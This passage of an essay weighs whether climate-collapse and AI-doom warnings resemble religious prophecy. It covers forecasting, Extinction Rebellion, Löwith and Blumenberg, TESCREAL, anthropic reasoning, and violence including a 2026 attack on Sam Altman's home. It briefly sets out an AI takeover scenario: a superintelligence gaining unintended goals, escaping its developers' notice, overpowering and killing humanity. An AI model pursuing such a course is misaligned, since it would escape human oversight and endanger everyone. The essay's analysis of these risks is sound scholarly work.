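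Landau-Taylor is right that arithmetic cannot improve a guess, and Ord's estimate of one in five would be no better supported if someone calculated it to three decimal places. But Cotra's admission is what the test of open reasons requires, since she told readers where the analysis was weakest. Nor can anyone know that the risk is low if nobody can estimate it. Landau-Taylor is also making a forecast, without a number or a model, when he writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation.

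He cites Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock as arguing that predictions of events like the arrival of superintelligence "are not informative". Their paper is more hopeful. They expect accuracy to fall towards chance as forecasts reach further ahead, but even if forecasts for 2030 turned out to be poor, they would not "write off X-risk tournaments".

Their reason is that policymakers who can change course can often manage with a series of short forecasts. They consider a forecast useful when it is accurate and arrives early enough for people to act. A warning about tomorrow may be accurate but too late, while one about 2100 leaves time to act but is probably little better than a guess. They suggest that the most useful range is five to ten years if accuracy fades quickly and twenty to forty if it fades slowly. These ranges are their own guesses, because the paper proposes future tournaments and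 does not report results.

Karger and colleagues also propose a way to get feedback on questions that nobody can resolve for decades. Two teams of good forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, and the organisers score the predictions within days, which gives the forecasters a reason to think carefully. But Karger and colleagues concede that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. This is a serious problem if everyone has read the same essays about AI.

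The paper gives Landau-Taylor some support. Karger and colleagues advise policymakers to be wary of very long-range forecasts, such as estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. They would not reject a forecast about the next three years for the same reason.

They also note that in Philip Tetlock's earlier research, the more prominent experts tended to be less accurate. They predict that people who believe a catastrophe is imminent will be the most willing to overstate its probability and to deny doing so. They offer no evidence for this prediction, but someone who thinks that politicians ignore any probability below 10 per cent does have a motive to say 20 per cent.

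### Whether campaigners keep the probabilities

Extinction Rebellion relies on science more openly than most protest movements do. *The role of scientific knowledge in Extinction Rebellion's communication of climate futures* (2023) analyses the 207 press releases that the British movement published in 2019 and interviews from the 2021 United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The researchers found that the movement treated science as a supreme authority and combined it with a fixed deadline and a prediction that society would collapse.

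Their main complaint is political. If science alone determines what to do, citizens have little left to argue about, including who should bear the costs. Their findings are mixed on the question of prophecy. Unlike Matthys, the movement defers to people who publish their reasons, which counts in its favour. But the IPCC has not predicted the collapse of society, and a fixed deadline leaves out the likelihoods and ranges in its findings.

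The worst lapses came from individuals. In August 2019 Roger Hallam told the BBC that, according to science, six billion people would die this century. Scientists who reviewed the claim for the fact-checking site Climate Feedback found no support for it. Although Hallam appealed to science rather than God, his claim was closer to prophecy than anything in the IPCC's reports, because he presented his own forecast as a scientific finding.

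Jem Bendell set out his evidence in *Deep Adaptation*, so others could check it. Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt did so in July 2020 in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. They agreed that climate change is extremely dangerous, but argued that Bendell had relied on scientists with outlying views and misread other research, particularly on Arctic ice loss and methane release. They did not think the evidence made collapse inevitable.

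One of Bendell's fears was that warming would release large amounts of methane frozen beneath the Arctic seabed. In its assessment the following year, the IPCC judged it very unlikely that such deposits would noticeably change the course of emissions this century. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "very unlikely" means a chance of up to 10 per cent. Bendell's fear was therefore not absurd, but a chance that low cannot support a claim that collapse is inevitable.

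Bendell rejected much of the criticism, though he published a revised edition the same month. He changed the abstract to say that he believed near-term collapse to be inevitable, rather than simply that it was. The new wording makes clear that this is his opinion, but he still allows no chance that collapse won't happen. He fairly points out that climate scientists are not experts on how societies fail, but nobody else has a tested theory of it either, which is a reason for less certainty. Yves Cochet, who called collapse certain by about 2030, has at least given a date by which others can check his prediction.

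Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are a harder case. They give their reasons at book length, and anyone can dispute those reasons without caring who wrote them. Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about the most important question, when he stopped expecting superintelligence to be kind. But they leave very little room for doubt, and they give no date by which their prediction could be checked, so only building a superintelligence could show that they were wrong.

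Near-certainty can be justified, as when an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a bridge will fall if someone removes its supports. But a prediction that depends on several uncertain steps can be near-certain only if each step is even more certain. Suppose doom requires four things: that a superintelligence acquires goals nobody intended, that its developers fail to notice in time, that it can overpower humanity, and that it then kills everyone. If each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, the probability of doom is only about 66 per cent. For that to reach 95 per cent, each would need a chance of almost 99 per cent.

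Soares has argued that this gets the structure backwards, because survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If humanity needs four separate successes and has an even chance of each, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving. The arithmetic is equally sound in both versions. Which one fits depends on how hard it is to give an AI the goals its developers want and how much warning they would get, and researchers who have studied both questions for years disagree. That disagreement is the best reason to doubt a risk estimate above 95 per cent, but it is not a reason to prefer one near zero.

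The reply that an estimate is not a prophecy fully answers the charge of prophecy against the IPCC. It also answers the charge against most AI risk researchers, provided they say what event they mean and by when. A critic can still say that these researchers are guessing, and would be largely right about their estimates of extinction by 2100.

Campaigners can use the reply only for claims that keep the uncertainty of their sources. It defends an Extinction Rebellion leaflet that quotes the IPCC accurately as well as it defends the IPCC, but it does not defend Hallam's prediction of six billion deaths or Bendell's of inevitable collapse. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on revelation or ask for trust, so they are not prophets in the sense that Matthys was. But they cannot defend their near-certainty by citing other people's modest estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5 per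 cent thinks their prediction is very probably wrong.

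## Whether a religious likeness shows that a warning is false

Critics who call a movement religious usually want people to stop believing its warnings. To get from the likeness to that conclusion, they need a genealogical argument, which discredits a belief by showing where it came from. Roughly, the argument is:

1. The belief that climate change or AI will bring catastrophe has the form of a religious belief about the end of the world.
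2. Beliefs of that form come from processes that don't track the truth, such as fear of death, inherited stories or loyalty to a prophet.
3. So the belief is unsupported.

Even if both premises were true, the warning might still be correct. If a father would think his daughter the best violinist in the orchestra however she played, his opinion is no evidence of how well she plays, but she may still be the best. At most, a genealogical argument justifies returning to the view we held before we heard the warning.

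### From the form of a belief to its source

Whether a warning has a religious form depends on who gives it. The IPCC's findings have almost none of the features of millenarianism. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a near and total end, but not a kingdom of the saved. Even if the likeness were complete, a critic would still have to show that the belief came from a bad source, because people can reach beliefs of the same form in very different ways.

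Even a warning that came from a religious source could still be true. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that the goddess Namagiri showed him formulas in his dreams. Rejecting the formulas for that reason would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin when its origin doesn't bear on whether it is true. Other mathematicians had to work through the mathematics to prove most of the formulas and to find that some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong.

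Religious movements can also be right about worldly facts. Overland compares climate activism with the American civil rights movement, which had passionate followers, made moral condemnations and was led by a minister, Martin Luther King Jr. The civil rights movement was far more religious than Extinction Rebellion, and it correctly said that officials in the southern states were keeping black citizens from voting, as anyone could confirm from the electoral rolls.

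But some arguments about origins are sound. A debunking argument works if it shows that people would hold a belief whatever the evidence. The nineteenth-century American preacher William Miller, for example, took a line in the Book of Daniel about 2,300 days, read the days as years, counted from 457 BC and concluded that the world would end in 1843. He would have got the same answer whether or not the world was about to end, so his belief was no evidence either way.

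In a speech that Overland quotes, Tony Abbott, a former Australian prime minister, tried to debunk climate science by likening it to religion. He complained that believers treat fires, floods, unusual heat and unusual cold alike as proof of climate change, and saw "almost a religious aspect" in this. His implied test is reasonable, because if people count every possible observation as support for a belief, they aren't basing it on observations. Some campaigners fail this test by blaming every storm on warming before anyone has studied the storm.

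Climate scientists make claims that evidence could disprove. They infer warming mainly from temperature records and the physics of carbon dioxide, and they would have had to reconsider if the world had cooled for fifty years while the gas built up. When they study whether warming made a particular drought or flood more likely, they sometimes find no clear effect.

With AI, it is harder to tell whether the people who fear superintelligence would still fear it if it were going to be harmless. Some of their beliefs respond to evidence. Forecasters revise their dates, and Yudkowsky gave up his early belief that a superintelligence would be kind. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so less evidence could correct a mistake about how one would behave. Some people probably came to believe in AI doom because their friends did, and would have believed it whether or not it was true.

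This is a good reason to discount those people's testimony, but not the argument about misaligned goals, because a reader can examine that argument without knowing why anyone else accepts it.

The same method can be applied to people who are not worried. Overland suggests that people whose lives have been free of upheaval come to assume that change will be gradual. They would assume this whether or not a disaster was coming, so their calm is not evidence of safety.

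### Löwith, Blumenberg and inherited questions

The most famous genealogical argument of this kind traced optimism about history to religion. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith examined philosophers from Voltaire to Marx who saw history as progress. Most of them thought that progress was inevitable and that even dark ages were preparing the next advance. Löwith thought this pattern could only have come from Judaism and Christianity. The ancient Greeks and Romans had seen history as a cycle of growth and decay, whereas Jews and Christians introduced a single history that moves towards a final fulfilment. Löwith argued that the philosophers kept the hope of fulfilment but dropped God, and he wrote that the modern mind "sees with one eye of faith and the other of reason."

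Hans Blumenberg criticised this theory in a 1962 lecture and then in a long book, translated into English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg 1983). He has two main objections. One is that progress is too different from the Last Judgement to be a version of it. God brings about the Last Judgement from outside history, whereas people make progress through their own work. For most of the Christian era, people also feared the final events more than they hoped for them, which gave them little encouragement to build a better future.

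Blumenberg also objects that the idea of progress has a better explanation. In the seventeenth century, scientists stopped treating Aristotle as the final authority and began to see knowledge as something many people build up over generations. Writers and artists likewise stopped treating the ancients as models no one could equal. Later thinkers generalized from these two experiences to technology and society, and eventually to history as a whole.

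Blumenberg used the term "reoccupation" to explain why progress so often looks like a religious idea. Fernández (2021), in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness*, describes this as finding new solutions to questions carried over from an earlier age. Christianity had taught Europeans to ask where history as a whole was going. When they stopped accepting its answer, they kept asking the question and stretched the modest idea of scientific progress to answer it. According to Torbidoni (2020), in *Una reevaluación del debate Löwith-Blumenberg en torno al surgimiento de la modernidad*, Blumenberg thought Löwith had wrongly assumed that Christianity owned some original content that modern thinkers later took.

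The age of the Earth shows why the difference matters. In 1650 Archbishop James Ussher used the Bible to date the Creation to 4004 BC. Geologists may well have inherited some of their interest in the question from people like Ussher, but they now use radioactive decay to answer it, and put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years.

Scholars still disagree about whether Löwith or Blumenberg was right. Detlaf defends Löwith in *Karl Löwith’s secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg’s critique*. But even if Löwith was entirely right, that would not help much in deciding whether a warning is true. The alternative he came to favour, a return to the cyclical universe of the Stoics, also has religious roots. If every large view of history has religious roots, we can't use those roots to decide which view to accept.

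Moynihan applies the dispute to AI. He calls Löwith's strategy "genealogical undermining" and sides with Blumenberg. One of his examples is the atheist philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote with self-pity about the eventual death of the sun and everything humans have made. Moynihan thinks people feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still expects it. The physics Russell relied on was respectable, and only his despair needs a religious explanation. Moynihan finds a similar leftover expectation in debates about AI.

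Moynihan also traces the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its critics back to early Christian and medieval ideas about perfection. In Greek, the word for "perfect" is related to the words for "end" and "die", and some early Christian and medieval thinkers believed that a perfected mind would leave everything human behind. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval heretics, wanted to become divine at once by throwing off moral restraint. Moynihan compares them to the accelerationists.

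The parallel is clever, but it is weak evidence that the modern idea descends from Gregory's, because he doesn't trace how it got from Gregory to a computer scientist in California. People who want to slow down AI also have a simpler motive than Gregory's, since they think AI might kill them.

Moynihan defends a mild suspicion of ideas that were popular long before anyone scrutinised them, because they may still appeal to people for reasons other than evidence. That is a sensible reason to check such ideas more carefully. He also notes that people who expose "secular religions" often assume they have no religious inheritance themselves, which he thinks is impossible.

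### Torres, van Geuns and "secular religion"

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the best-known argument of this type against the AI world. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. The oldest is transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan through technology. The others include rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

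In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig that June, Torres writes that "a bunch of 20th-century atheists" found their lives lacked meaning and invented "a new, secular religion". A secular religion is a body of belief without gods that is said to fill the role of a religion. The one Torres describes promises eternal life, a heaven that people build themselves, and resurrection for those who have their bodies frozen. Its God is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would instead be its demon if it turned on us.

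Torres counts Yudkowsky and Andreessen as members of the same faith because both see advanced technology as the way to a wonderful future, though the two disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone. After leaving the evangelical faith of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is good evidence of Torres's own motives, but other people may have come to the same beliefs differently.

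Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Torres replied that some anger is justified when a movement is powerful and dangerous. In Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan makes the more specific objection that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises behind the conversations they are having. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

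Brennan also thinks it misleading to group Andreessen with people who worry about AI safety. Brennan reads Andreessen as expecting AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates expect it to be able to kill everyone or make everyone immortal. If Brennan is right, the label hides the main disagreement.

Torres also makes a frightening prediction, that even the best outcome of the race to build AGI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Torres was raised on evangelical prophecies, but that would be a poor reason to dismiss this warning as just another apocalypse, and a likeness to religious prophecy is no better a reason to ignore Yudkowsky.

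Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Torres in August 2026 in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age*. She thinks Torres uses "secular religion" to arouse suspicion, as if exposing a fake. She writes that scholars of religion soon learn that a commitment to rescuing dupes tends to hide more than it reveals. She calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that there is something to investigate.

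She replies similarly to the claim by Torres and Gebru that the ideas behind AI development are rooted in eugenics. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so a connection with it is too common to discredit anything in particular. Statistics, for instance, developed alongside eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also pioneered the use of correlation, but people don't reject drug trials for using it.

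Van Geuns follows her own guidepost and finds a story about succession. Galton wanted eugenics to take over from religion and carry humanity more quickly in the direction it was already going. Sam Altman of OpenAI now thanks our parents and grandparents for building the "scaffolding" of an "intelligence age". Dario Amodei describes a future of peace and prosperity and writes that AI "gets us there more quickly". In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen writes "we believe" as a creed would.

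Her examples all come from people who expect AI to do a lot of good, including Amodei, who warns against prophecies of salvation. A critic who rejects Yudkowsky's forecast because it resembles the disasters in Revelation should therefore also reject Andreessen's because it resembles the New Jerusalem. Rejecting both for this reason would teach us nothing about what AI will do.

Van Geuns's inquiry can help someone judge whether the forecasts are true, though she does not try to settle that herself. The story of succession assumes that intelligence is a single thing that societies built up and machines will inherit and increase. If that is wrong, both the hoped-for paradise and the feared takeover become less likely. Researchers can study this by checking whether systems that get better at mathematics also get better at tasks such as negotiating or running a factory.

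### The argument from failed predictions

A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on a theory about where beliefs come from, is that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has not ended. Briggs (2022) argued in *The AI messiah* that the belief that a superintelligence will soon arrive and transform everything resembles religious claims of a coming apocalypse and is equally likely to be wrong.

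The strength of this argument depends on which past predictions we count. If we count predictions that a god will arrive, the failure rate is 100 per cent. If we count warnings about powerful new technologies, the record is mixed, because the physicists who warned about atomic bombs were right that someone could build them. Landau-Taylor's list of modern apocalypses also includes real dangers that people reduced. Newcomers with better technology have sometimes destroyed whole societies. In 1835 two Māori tribes armed with muskets invaded the Chatham Islands and killed or enslaved the Moriori, who had a tradition of non-violence. AI has something in common with each of these classes, and nobody has a neutral way to choose which one to count.

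In comments on a reply to his essay, Briggs stood by the comparison and called the likeness "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". But he also mentioned an explanation in which the danger is real. If AI risk is strange and hard to describe, people may fall back on a story they already know, and in a Christian culture that story will include a messiah.

One version of the argument upholds the charge against AI researchers who fear extinction but not against climate scientists. It compares both groups with evangelicals who expect the end times. The evangelicals rely on scripture, and the dates they predict keep proving wrong. Climate scientists use a method that can correct their mistakes, most of their past projections were accurate, and they expect familiar causes to keep working as they do now. AI researchers, according to this argument, are more like the evangelicals because they expect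 a sudden break in history, draw on stories with Christian roots, and work in a field that has always fallen short of expectations.

There was once quite good evidence that AI had fallen short of expectations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that most people in AI research felt let down by the previous twenty-five years. In 1981 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, which cost about $850 million and ended quietly in 1992. Funding dried up for a period after each episode.

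The premise that AI always disappoints has become less plausible since then. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. Anyone who dismissed the danger mainly because AI always disappoints should now be much more worried. Even in 1992, the failures showed only that powerful AI was not close, and were no evidence that it would be safe when it came.

Faster progress does not prove the warning right. But the argument also makes an unfair comparison between climate scientists' record on temperature and AI researchers' prediction of a catastrophe that has not happened. Extinction by AI should be compared with the collapse of society, which climate models have no record of predicting either.

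People who fear AI expect the sudden break to come from AI speeding up AI research. They may be wrong, but their claim is about ordinary cause and effect, and researchers can measure how much of that research AI is doing.

### How much the form should count

The likeness could still be some evidence against a warning. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10 per cent of warnings of global catastrophe are true, and that 90 per cent of the false warnings and 60 per cent of the true ones take an apocalyptic form. Out of 1,000 warnings, 810 of the 900 false ones and 60 of the 100 true ones would then take that form. A warning of this form would have a 60 in 870 chance of being true, so the form lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

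If only 10 per cent of true warnings sound apocalyptic, then 10 true warnings and the same 810 false ones do, and the probability that an apocalyptic-sounding warning is true falls to about 1 per cent. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often true warnings sound apocalyptic.

True warnings of extinction probably take a millenarian form quite often. Someone who truthfully warns that everyone may die has to say that the world as we know it may end. If the danger is near, or most people have not noticed it, she will say that too. She will also borrow the language of her culture. The physicists who made the first atomic bomb code-named its test Trinity, and the bomb worked. So 60 per cent is a more reasonable estimate than 10 for the share of true extinction warnings that take this form, and it may be too low. If true warnings took the form as often as false ones, the form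 would not help us tell them apart.

A figure as low as 10 per cent makes more sense for features that the danger does not explain. A real asteroid would give an astronomer no reason to say that only her followers will survive. Suppose that 2 per cent of true warnings and 40 per cent of false ones include a promise that believers will be spared. A warning with this promise would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of being true. Without it, the chance would rise from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. The AI doom movement expects nobody to be spared, so on these figures the comparison with the elect at Münster would count slightly in its favour.

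Direct evidence about the danger can outweigh a warning's religious likeness. Suppose a test result is twenty times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. That result would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 69 per cent. If the likeness had first lowered the probability to 7 per cent, the result would raise it to about 60 per cent. If the likeness had lowered it to 1 per cent, the result would raise it to about 17 per cent, which is still above the original 10.

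Holding an apocalyptic tone against a warning can also count the same fault twice. The tone is a reason to suspect bad reasoning, so it should count for little after someone has checked the reasoning. Scientists have checked the main claims about warming so thoroughly that the tone of a climate march has no bearing on whether those claims are true. People who have studied the argument for AI doom for years still disagree about it, so a reader who can't judge it may reasonably trust it a little less because of its tone. The same reader should also be more skeptical of the promise that AI will abolish death, because it sounds religious too.

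### Extinction leaves no witnesses

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, but nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues, in reply to Briggs, that we would therefore see the same record of failure whether extinction had been very unlikely or had been quite likely and we had been lucky. The essay takes the idea from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who call it the "anthropic shadow" and think it makes us underestimate dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

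A reader objected in the comments that survival is evidence of safety, using an example about coins and coloured tiles. The point is easier to see with planets. Imagine 1,000 safe inhabited planets and 1,000 dangerous ones, where the inhabitants have a 50 per cent chance of dying out each century. After three centuries, all the safe planets and about 125 of the dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Someone alive on one of these planets who does not know which kind it is should think it is probably safe, because eight out of nine planets that still have inhabitants are safe.

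A reply in the same discussion was that survivors learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else, however dangerous their planet is. Which side is right depends on whether we should treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, and philosophers disagree about that. Either way, a record without catastrophe is less reassuring than it looks, since the people on the 125 dangerous planets have the same record.

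The selection effect is also limited, because it hides only disasters that leave nobody to record them. The prophets at Münster expected to survive, and would have recorded it if the rest of the world had perished at Easter 1534. Miller's followers and Paul Ehrlich's readers would also have known if the predictions had come true. The selection effect therefore gives no reason to discount these failures. The same will be true of Yves Cochet's prediction if globalised society is still working well after 2030, because a collapse would leave billions of people to notice it.

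If disasters big enough to kill everyone were common, we would also expect to find traces of many slightly smaller ones, such as craters left by asteroids. Another reader of the essay pointed out that scientists know of few, if any, natural events that came close to wiping out humanity, which is some reassurance about asteroids and volcanoes.

Even apart from selection, it is much less reassuring about AI, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so humanity has not yet survived one. A man who has never smoked can't learn how dangerous cigarettes are from having reached sixty. Modern societies have not lived through three degrees of warming either, but they have lived through droughts, floods and failed harvests, and historians can at least study which societies coped.

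## Violence, emergency rule and passivity

People can be right about a danger and still respond to it badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying, even though driving was still more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the extra traffic killed about 1,500 people within a year. So even someone who accepts the warnings about climate or AI can reasonably worry about how believing them affects people.

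Some critics worry that people who expect the end will turn violent or accept a dictator, while others worry that they will give up. Both could be true of different people, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### From medieval sects to dictatorships

The first worry, about violence, comes mostly from Norman Cohn. He believed that the hopes of the medieval sects survived underground for centuries, surfaced briefly in the English Civil War and the French Revolution, and returned in secular form under Hitler and Stalin. In a passage that Skrimshire quotes, Cohn wrote that "the demand itself remained unchanged" throughout.

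The historical link is controversial, but such a hope could plausibly lead to cruelty. Someone who expects a perfect and permanent world can excuse almost any crime that brings it closer, because its endless benefits would outweigh any temporary suffering.

The British philosopher John Gray extended Cohn's theory in *Black Mass* (2007), adding American-style global capitalism and the politics of climate change to the list of millenarianism's heirs. He thought climate campaigners shared the promise of a new utopia on earth, though he did not accuse them of the same violence. He thought the search for a planetary solution to climate change was delusional because it depended on myths of "teleology and ultimate harmony".

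This is a weak objection to climate policy. The Montreal Protocol was a planetary solution to ozone depletion, and the governments that signed it had to agree only about certain chemicals, not about the purpose of history. A category that includes Stalin, global capitalism and emissions treaties is also of little use for predicting who will be violent.

Skrimshire replies to Cohn and Gray with examples of peaceful millenarians. In 1649 Gerrard Winstanley and a small group of followers, known as the Diggers, began growing vegetables on common land at St George's Hill, south-west of London. They were explicitly pacifist and hoped for the millennium promised in the Book of Revelation, when the earth would become "a common treasury for all". Local landowners harassed them and drove them off within about a year. Skrimshire acknowledges that one historian doubts whether Winstanley was consistently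 a millenarian, but Cohn's own book includes other peaceful cases, such as the Franciscan Spirituals.

The Diggers show that millenarians can be peaceful, but they don't show how often millenarians are violent. To find that out, someone would have to list both peaceful and violent millenarian movements and compare them with movements that had similar grievances but no millenarian beliefs. Neither Cohn nor Skrimshire does this, though Skrimshire accepts that Cohn gives an "indispensable warning" about how often millenarianism and violence have occurred together.

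Skrimshire also draws on the social theorist Alberto Toscano, who wrote a history of the idea of fanaticism. Defenders of the existing order have used "fanatic" against abolitionists, feminists, civil rights campaigners, and Muslim and Hindu subjects of the British Empire. Skrimshire mentions Nelson Mandela and the suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst. Opponents called them fanatics and terrorists, but people now almost treat them as saints.

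Pankhurst and Mandela are awkward examples if the aim is to show that so-called fanatics are harmless. Pankhurst's followers smashed windows, set fire to buildings and planted bombs, and Mandela helped to found the armed wing of the African National Congress. Both were right, she about votes for women and he about apartheid. Calling people fanatics is therefore little guide to whether their cause is just, but a just cause can still have dangerous supporters.

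Cohn's worry can apply to the climate collapse and AI doom movements even though most of their members do not expect a perfect world. Fear of extinction can excuse drastic acts as easily as hope of paradise can, because someone who believes that every human life is at stake may conclude that any act to prevent extinction is justified.

### Emergency and democracy

Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge, objects to the phrase "climate emergency". Governments declare emergencies to suspend normal procedures and civil liberties, and he thinks the language of climate emergency comes dangerously close to this.

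Skrimshire shares the worry, though he does not want to give up millenarian ideas altogether. He cites the scientist James Lovelock, who first proposed the Gaia hypothesis and suggested in 2010 that it might be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while. He also notes that some writers on climate have borrowed from Carl Schmitt, a leading Nazi jurist. Schmitt complained that liberals turn every conflict into "an everlasting discussion", and thought that in an emergency the sovereign must break the normal law and decide. Schmitt's view can appeal to people who have watched decades of slow climate negotiations, but it also lets the ruler decide how long the emergency lasts.

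So far, declaring a climate emergency has not had this effect in Britain. Parliament declared one in 2019 and adopted the target of net zero emissions by 2050, but it did not suspend anyone's rights. Extinction Rebellion wanted a citizens' assembly to decide on the measures, which would have meant more discussion. In 2022 and 2023 Parliament did give the police more power to control protests, which restricted the campaigners who had called for the emergency. Ministers justified the new powers partly by pointing to climate campaigners who blocked roads.

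This evidence covers only one country over a few years, and Hulme's fear is more plausible if the damage becomes much worse. Democracies can suspend ordinary freedoms quickly when people are frightened. During the Covid pandemic, governments closed schools and confined people to their homes within weeks, with wide public support, though most lifted the restrictions later.

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw worries that talk of universal catastrophe takes the politics out of climate change. If the danger threatens all of humanity, everyone appears to be on the same side, and people can easily forget that some caused far more emissions than others, or that a policy can make some richer and others poorer.

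In 2018, the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut emissions. Protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country. Many complained that the elite talked about the end of the world while people like them worried about getting to the end of the month. The government dropped the increase. A driver could accept all the IPCC's findings and still think the tax fell on the wrong people.

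Hulme fears that governments will override their opponents, and Swyngedouw fears that people will stop seeing what there is to oppose. Neither fear is a reason to doubt the science, and the remedy for both is much the same, which is to keep arguing openly about who should pay and who should decide.

Some critics of the AI doom movement complain, much as Swyngedouw does, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested this. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about how readers respond to headlines, but it does not show how politicians or charities divide their time and money, where a distraction could matter more.

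### The conduct of climate activists

Extinction Rebellion has been committed to nonviolence since it began. Seagrave describes a "pacifist discipline" that holds together people who disagree about much else.

The movement's record mostly matches its commitment to nonviolence. Police arrested more than 1,000 people during the London protests of April 2019 and more than 1,700 that October, largely for refusing to leave roads and bridges. But the movement does not count all property damage as violence. In April 2021 seven women broke windows at the London headquarters of Barclays, a bank that lends to fossil fuel companies. They wore patches with a slogan recalling the suffragettes, "better broken windows than broken promises". A jury convicted them of criminal damage, and the judge gave them suspended sentences.

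Some critics on the left think the climate movement is too peaceful. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar who wrote *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, argues that climate activists should be willing to sabotage fossil fuel equipment. His complaint would make no sense if Extinction Rebellion resembled the Anabaptists at Münster, who made being unbaptised punishable by death.

Earth First! was more willing to damage property. *Why We Must Stop Saying “Climate Apocalypse”* (Flannery, 2024) describes members who poured syrup into the fuel tanks of construction machines and tried to sabotage power lines at a nuclear plant. Flannery says most radical environmentalists have rejected violence against people. But Dave Foreman called those who were ravaging the environment the "Humanpox", a label that makes it easier to hurt people by treating them as a disease. He even believed that they had different ancestors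 from environmentalists.

In the 1990s a more extreme underground network, the Earth Liberation Front, began burning buildings in the United States. Its 1998 fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, did about $12 million of damage. Nobody died in its American attacks, although arson can easily kill. So a millenarian environmental movement produced serious crime at its edges, but nothing close to a massacre. The arsonists were not members of today's climate groups.

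Even nonviolent protest may reduce support for its cause. Flannery cites a poll from October 2022, after activists threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, in which 46 per cent of respondents said that disruptive protests reduced their support for action on climate change and only 13 per cent said that they increased it. People are not always good at judging what changed their minds, and someone who never supported climate action could say that protests had reduced their support. But the poll is a reason to doubt that disruption wins over the people it annoys.

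### Violence and the fear of AI

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, a man began hitting the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

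Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a twenty-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege that he was carrying kerosene and a document in which he discussed "our impending extinction" and admitted trying to kill Altman. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California adds that he urged others to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. He allegedly wrote that if Altman survived "by some miracle", it would be a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

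California charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). If the allegations are true, this is the clearest case of someone trying to kill because he feared extinction by AI.

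The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the suspect a PauseAI member and the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology". PauseAI denies that he was a member. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and said he had joined the group's public forum on Discord about two years earlier. He posted 34 messages there. PauseAI told the Associated Press that none contained an explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous".

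Joining an open forum is a weak connection, and PauseAI could not have given him orders. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that he took the idea of impending extinction from people like its members. But a great many people have read the same warnings, and Ellis and colleagues report only one serious attempt at harm amid a surge of threats. If the belief predictably led to violence, there should have been far more of it. Even so, a belief that makes only one reader in a million violent can lead to a death if enough people hold it.

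Some threats against AI companies come from motives other than fear of extinction, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the anger at these companies to the doom movement. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis and colleagues also describe a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees as punishment for a supposed theft.

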